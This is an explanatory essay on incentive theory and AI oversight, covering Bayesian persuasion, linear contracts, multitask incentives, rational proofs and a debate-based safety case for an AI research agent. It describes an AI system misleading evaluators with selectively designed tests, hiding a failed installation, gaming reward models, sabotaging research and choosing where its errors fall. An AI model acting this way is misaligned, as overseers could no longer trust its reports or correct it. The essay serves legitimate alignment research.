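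Using participants from different developers would make such a rule harder to learn, but they may share mistakes learned from similar training data. Peer prediction can then reward evaluators who miss a fault more than one who catches it. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are faulty, and 10 of those delete customers who share a name. Most engineers approve these 10 but judge the other 90 correctly. Two such engineers always agree on the same program, and their judgements of two different programs match 52% of the time, so under the multi-task formula each scores 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. An engineer who also catches the 10 faults agrees with a typical colleague on 90% of programs, and their judgements of different programs match 50% of the time, so this engineer scores only 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

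If this engineer knows what the others will miss, approving those 10 programs raises the score to 0.48. The only evaluator who was honest and correct at the start now has a reason to misreport. The developers could reverse that incentive by including programs with the same fault among their golden questions, but only if they already knew about the fault.

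## Guarantees against a system whose options are unknown

Golden questions can only test for faults that developers already know about. Training a capable system raises a similar problem, because the system may gain abilities that nobody foresaw. It might learn a new way to produce convincing evidence, or find an easy way to get a high score. Developers want guarantees that don't depend on a list of everything the system can do.

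Economics and complexity theory offer a few guarantees against a system whose options are unknown. Most concern a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it but has its own aims. Here the developers are the principal and the system is the agent. The theorems assume that the agent picks whatever gives it the highest payoff, which is only approximately true of a trained model.

### Evidence that the system controls

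Suppose 30% of a system's programs are good, and an evaluator approves any program that seems at least 50% likely to be good. The evaluator would reject everything with no evidence and approve 30% with complete evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that whoever designs the tests can get 60% approved, even if the evaluator knows exactly how the tests work and why they were chosen. The paper's example is a prosecutor who decides which investigations to run before a judge gives a verdict.

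The sender's best test passes every good program and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Out of 100 programs, 30 good and 30 bad ones pass. A program that passes is therefore 50% likely to be good, which is just enough for approval. The evaluator reasons correctly but is right about only 70 programs, the same number as if it had rejected everything, so only the sender benefits from the evidence.

Rational updating requires only that the evaluator's beliefs average out to the original 30%. They do if the evaluator gives 60 programs a 50% chance each of being good and the other 40 no chance. In general, if a share p of programs is good and the evaluator's threshold is t, the sender can get at most a share p/t approved, or all of them if p is above t. Raising the threshold to 90% cuts approvals to 33%, nearly all of which are deserved.

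The approval rule also removes the system's incentive to write better programs once half of them are good, because the evaluator then approves everything without any evidence.

Developers choose the reward, so they can change the sender's incentives. If they reward the system with the evaluator's probability that a program is good, the average reward is 0.3 whichever tests are used, so misleading tests gain the system nothing. If they reward the square of that probability, the system earns 0.09 on average with no evidence, 0.15 with the misleading test and 0.30 with complete evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best for the sender whenever its payoff curves upwards in the evaluator's belief, as the square does. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that most economic models treat the sender's aims as fixed, but training can change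 an AI system's aims.

The 60% limit covers every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't depend on a list of the system's abilities. But it relies on Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumptions that the evaluator sees how the sender designed the test and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. Kamenica (2019) likewise describes the theory as one of decision makers who understand how information is generated.

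Evaluators in RLHF usually have no such understanding. If they wrongly believe that only good programs pass, the system can pass all 100 and get every one approved. The system that hid its failed CUDA installation also broke the rule against concealment. In practice, a misleading system can therefore get more than 60% of its programs approved.

### Paying a share of the result

A different guarantee covers actions the principal has never thought of. Suppose a company knows that an agent can do a job worth £100 at a cost to the agent of £25 in effort. The agent may also have any number of options unknown to the company. The company offers the agent half the value of whatever the agent produces.

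The known job pays the agent £50 and takes effort that costs it £25, leaving £25. The agent will do something else only if that leaves it at least as much on average. Effort never costs less than zero, so the agent's pay must average at least £25. The company keeps as much as it pays the agent, so it also gets at least £25 on average, whatever else the agent can do.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proves that no other contract, however complicated, can guarantee more than the best contract of this form. If the known job is worth y and costs c, the best share is √(c/y), which guarantees (√y − √c)². In this example the best share is one half. A 40% share would guarantee only £22.50, and a 60% share £23.33. Carroll suggests that choosing a contract at random might improve on this, but leaves the question open.

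A contract with a pass mark shows why sharing works. Suppose the company instead pays £50 for anything worth at least £50. The known job still earns the agent £25 after costs. But if the agent finds a free way to produce something worth exactly £50, it keeps the full £50 and the company gets nothing. Under the half share, the same discovery would earn the agent only £25 and leave the company with at least its guarantee. An evaluator's approval often works like this pass mark.

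Unlike wages, training rewards cost the developer nothing. If the system received the full value of its output as reward, it would net at least 75 by the same reasoning, so its output would be worth at least that much. This would be an excellent guarantee if developers could observe the value.

People who train a system on human feedback usually can't observe the value of what it produces. Carroll's principal observes the agent's actual output, but a reward model only estimates what an evaluator would think of an output. If the reward model scores a worthless program at 100, the theorem guarantees only a high score, not any value.

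The theorem also assumes, as UK AISI notes, that the agent can't take actions that could severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage. Suppose the agent finds a gamble that costs nothing to enter and has a 60% chance of earning the company £100 and a 40% chance of losing it £1,000. The agent can't receive less than zero, so under the half share it gains £30 on average and takes the gamble, while the company loses £370 on average.

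A better contract doesn't solve this. Carroll explains that when the worst outcome isn't zero, the best contract pays the agent a share of the amount by which the result exceeds it. If the worst outcome is a loss of £1,000, the best share is about 15%, and it guarantees only that the average loss won't exceed about £207, so the company would do better not to hire the agent.

Carroll says his model doesn't suit agents with very large private benefits from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output. If the agent can gain £40 by doing something that produces nothing, the half share won't deter it, because the known job nets only £25. UK AISI's list of open problems includes which contract best balances the chance of severe harm against the system's usefulness.

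### Qualities that the reward leaves out

Even a harmless agent may neglect work that nobody measures. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argue that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) turned this argument into a theory of how strong incentives should be.

Suppose a programmer divides their time between passing tests, which the company measures, and making code clear, which it doesn't. An hour on tests is worth B₁ and an hour on clarity is worth B₂. Each extra hour on tests displaces d hours on clarity. If the measurements are exact, or the programmer doesn't mind risk, the best reward per hour of work on tests is

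B₁ − d × B₂

With B₁ and B₂ both 10 and d = 0.6, the best reward is 4 instead of 10. If clarity is worth 20, the best reward is −2, so the company should discourage work on tests even though that work is valuable. If writing tests makes the code easier to clarify, d is negative. With d = −0.6 and both kinds of work worth 10, the best reward rises to 16. When measurements are noisy and the programmer dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero.

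Holmstrom and Milgrom consider work that is worthless without its unmeasured part. If an hour on the measured task is just as tiring as an hour on the unmeasured one, any bonus for the measured task draws all the effort there. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage works because, in their model, people willingly do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

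A language model has no direct equivalent of a fixed wage, because it can't learn from a constant reward. The closest equivalent to a weak incentive is probably a large penalty τ for departing from the starting model. While the reward trains the model to pass tests, the penalty helps to keep its code clear, but only if the starting model already writes clear code.

This may be why Wen's model wrote more tangled programs after training on easy tests, though the limit on output length could also explain it.

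The theory is less useful when a system develops abilities that its developers did not foresee. Developers can estimate d and B₂ only for qualities they have thought of, and a new ability can change d. For example, a system that learns to recognise the test cases may stop producing the other qualities of a good program.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weak incentives. Developers could similarly train one model hard on checkable work and another only lightly on tasks that depend on judgement. But this works only when the tasks can be separated, and a program's correctness and clarity can't be, because both are properties of the same code.

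### Buying answers without checking them

Developers who want information rather than work may be able to buy true answers to questions they can't answer themselves. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) describes a weak verifier who buys answers from a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover wants only the highest average payment.

Suppose a program has 20 yes-or-no settings, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, and developers want to know how many of these make it crash. The system reports a number, which we can write as a share q of all combinations. The verifier then runs the program on one combination chosen at random and pays

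- 2q − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it crashes
- 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it doesn't

If the true share is p, reporting q instead lowers the prover's average payment by 2(q − p)². When 30% of combinations crash the program, the prover earns an average of 1.58 for reporting 30%, 1.50 for reporting 50%, and 1.40 for reporting zero. The verifier never learns whether the reported number was right, but knows that a self-interested prover had no reason to give a different one.

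This scoring rule resembles those behind peer prediction, but it compares the report with a random sample of the truth instead of a colleague's answer. Azar and Micali show that one message and one payment are enough for any problem in #P, the class of problems that count solutions. With many rounds of questions, a single prover can settle every problem in PSPACE, as two debaters can. Extra computing power doesn't help the prover earn more by lying, so the guarantee still holds under at least this kind of growth in ability.

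The incentive can be extremely small, though. With 20 settings, a count that is off by one lowers the average payment by about two trillionths. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) considers provers who are too lazy to find the right answer unless it pays noticeably more. The paper calls the loss from a wrong answer the utility gap and studies it under a fixed budget, because otherwise multiplying all the payments would widen the gap.

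This problem is harder in training. Azar and Micali's prover knows the payment rule and can work out the best report, while a model in training learns from payments that vary with the random sample. Suppose training uses the same runs of the program to score the correct count and a count that is off by one combination. It would take around a trillion runs to distinguish the difference from noise, while about a million would be enough to test every combination. Large errors are much easier to learn from, since about 20 runs would begin to separate a report of 30% from one of 50%.

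The outcome recorded for the randomly sampled run also has to be correct. If an evaluator judges that run and misses half of all crashes, the report that earns the most reward on average is 15% instead of 30%, so the system learns to predict the evaluator's judgment.

Finally, the prover must care only about the payment. A false report of zero lowers its average payment by only 0.18, so lying is worthwhile if the prover gains more than that from having the program approved. Developers could raise the payments to outweigh that motive, but only if they knew how strong it was.

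### A safety case built on debate

UK AISI hopes to combine theorems of this kind with evidence about real systems. Its alignment team aims for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team thinks experiments on current models are too weak to be the only evidence about future ones, and that complete formal verification is probably too hard.

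The team organises this work around safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results.

In their scenario, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, in place of one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate and continue the training while it is in use. To show that this arrangement is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

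1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly larger fraction ε.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

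The argument depends on all four claims. If a developer were 90% confident in each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, they could be only about 66% confident that all four were true.

The second claim is difficult because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare them with those of an imaginary process, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge assess every path through them. M would take too much computation to run, so developers would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M is nearly always right.

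M could be wrong even if its judges were careful. An argument might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and judges who see only the final subclaims wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch relies on, doesn't prevent this. Some true conclusions may also rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument, which is a particular concern for judgements about which research is promising.

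The judges' systematic errors matter too. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring them on questions with known answers, but they concede that the results may not carry over to other questions. Since a model simulates the human judges, developers would also have to show that the simulation is accurate.

### Equilibrium and what training reaches

Theorems about debate describe an equilibrium, but training only changes a network in small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob wins 60% of debates against Alice by criticising a program's comments. He could win 90% by testing the program on customers who share a name, but clumsy tests win only 40%. Each small step towards testing lowers his reward, so training leaves him criticising comments. Alice then has no reason to be honest about how the program handles customers who share a name.

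Buhl and colleagues call this kind of resting point a local equilibrium. Developers can get evidence of one by checking that further training brings diminishing returns. Showing that the equilibrium is also global requires more evidence. Buhl and colleagues cite efficient methods for solving games small enough to write out as a table, but accept that this is weak evidence about neural networks. UK AISI adds that learning theory guarantees convergence close to the best solution only for convex problems, in which every local optimum is also global, and neural network training is not convex.

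A system might also influence its own training by exploring some strategies and not others. Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of robust guarantees against this as a major gap.

### Where the remaining errors fall

Suppose the first three claims hold and the agent errs in 0.1% of its actions, or ten times in 10,000. If 20 of those 10,000 actions could ruin a project and the errors occur at random, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the 20 goes wrong. But if the errors occur where they do the most harm, all ten could be among the 20, even though the error rate is the same.

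UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where its failures occur, whereas learning theory usually treats failures as random draws from the data. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error and ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. An agent that made ten errors would be safe by this standard if it took a thousand bad actions, but not if it took eight.

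The fourth claim therefore depends on low stakes. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the next round of training, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows at most in proportion to

ρk√T

Making a hundred times as many decisions raises this limit only tenfold, so the average loss per decision can fall by a factor of ten. But if a single decision could destroy the company, ρ is enormous and the limit is too high to be useful. Carroll's guarantee fails for the same reason. Keeping the agent in an isolated data centre and resetting it regularly is meant to keep ρ small. Much of the safety therefore comes from the setting rather than the agent's training.

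The developers check the research paper more thoroughly because it leaves the data centre. They debate its accuracy several times and use it only if it passes every time. If 10% of bad papers pass each debate, and these failures are independent, only 0.1% pass three debates. But if the judges don't recognise a certain fault, a paper with that fault is as likely to pass three debates as one.

A system may be unsafe even if all its answers are correct. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that many tasks have a large number of acceptable solutions, and that a misaligned system could keep choosing ones that cause harm later. It proposes research into methods that would force the system to choose among the acceptable solutions at random.

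### Progress and criticism

When Buhl and colleagues published their sketch in May 2025, they didn't think anyone could yet make a strong argument for alignment on this basis. Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. The proof for prover-estimator debate appeared a month later and supports the second claim for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues had expected unstable arguments to make the protocol less useful but not unsafe, since it would return no answer.

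The simpler 2026 protocol should make the first claim easier to defend, because each debater's best strategy no longer depends on the other's. A network could still fail to learn honest play, as in Bob's case.

The experimental evidence has also improved. Elasky found that debate can help even judges who see all the evidence. But those gains came from a single critique, so we can infer little from them about whether long debates reach an equilibrium in training.

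Specialists in safety assurance, the field that produces safety cases for industries such as nuclear power, have criticised how alignment researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) objects to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. The paper also finds problems in how some alignment researchers lay out their arguments, because the notation should explain how evidence justifies each claim.

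The debate sketch is less exposed to the complaint about fixed standards because it describes one specific setting, but it is weaker on evidence. Its diagrams leave the space for evidence blank under two claims: that small disturbances won't change M's answers, and that the sketch has identified the main way training could miss the global equilibrium. The sketch calls the second claim "mostly a hunch". Leaving the spaces blank is honest and shows other researchers where to work, but a company couldn't rely on the argument with those gaps.

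In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau of UK AISI called existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight even if deceptive systems were not a concern.

One commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to work but thought many of its subproblems were worth solving. They also questioned the distinction between random and systematic human error, asking which errors would not count as systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of people. An engineer's slip late on a Friday looks random to a colleague, but a system that can predict when engineers are tired could learn to exploit it. Errors that average out when training a weak system may become systematic for a stronger one.
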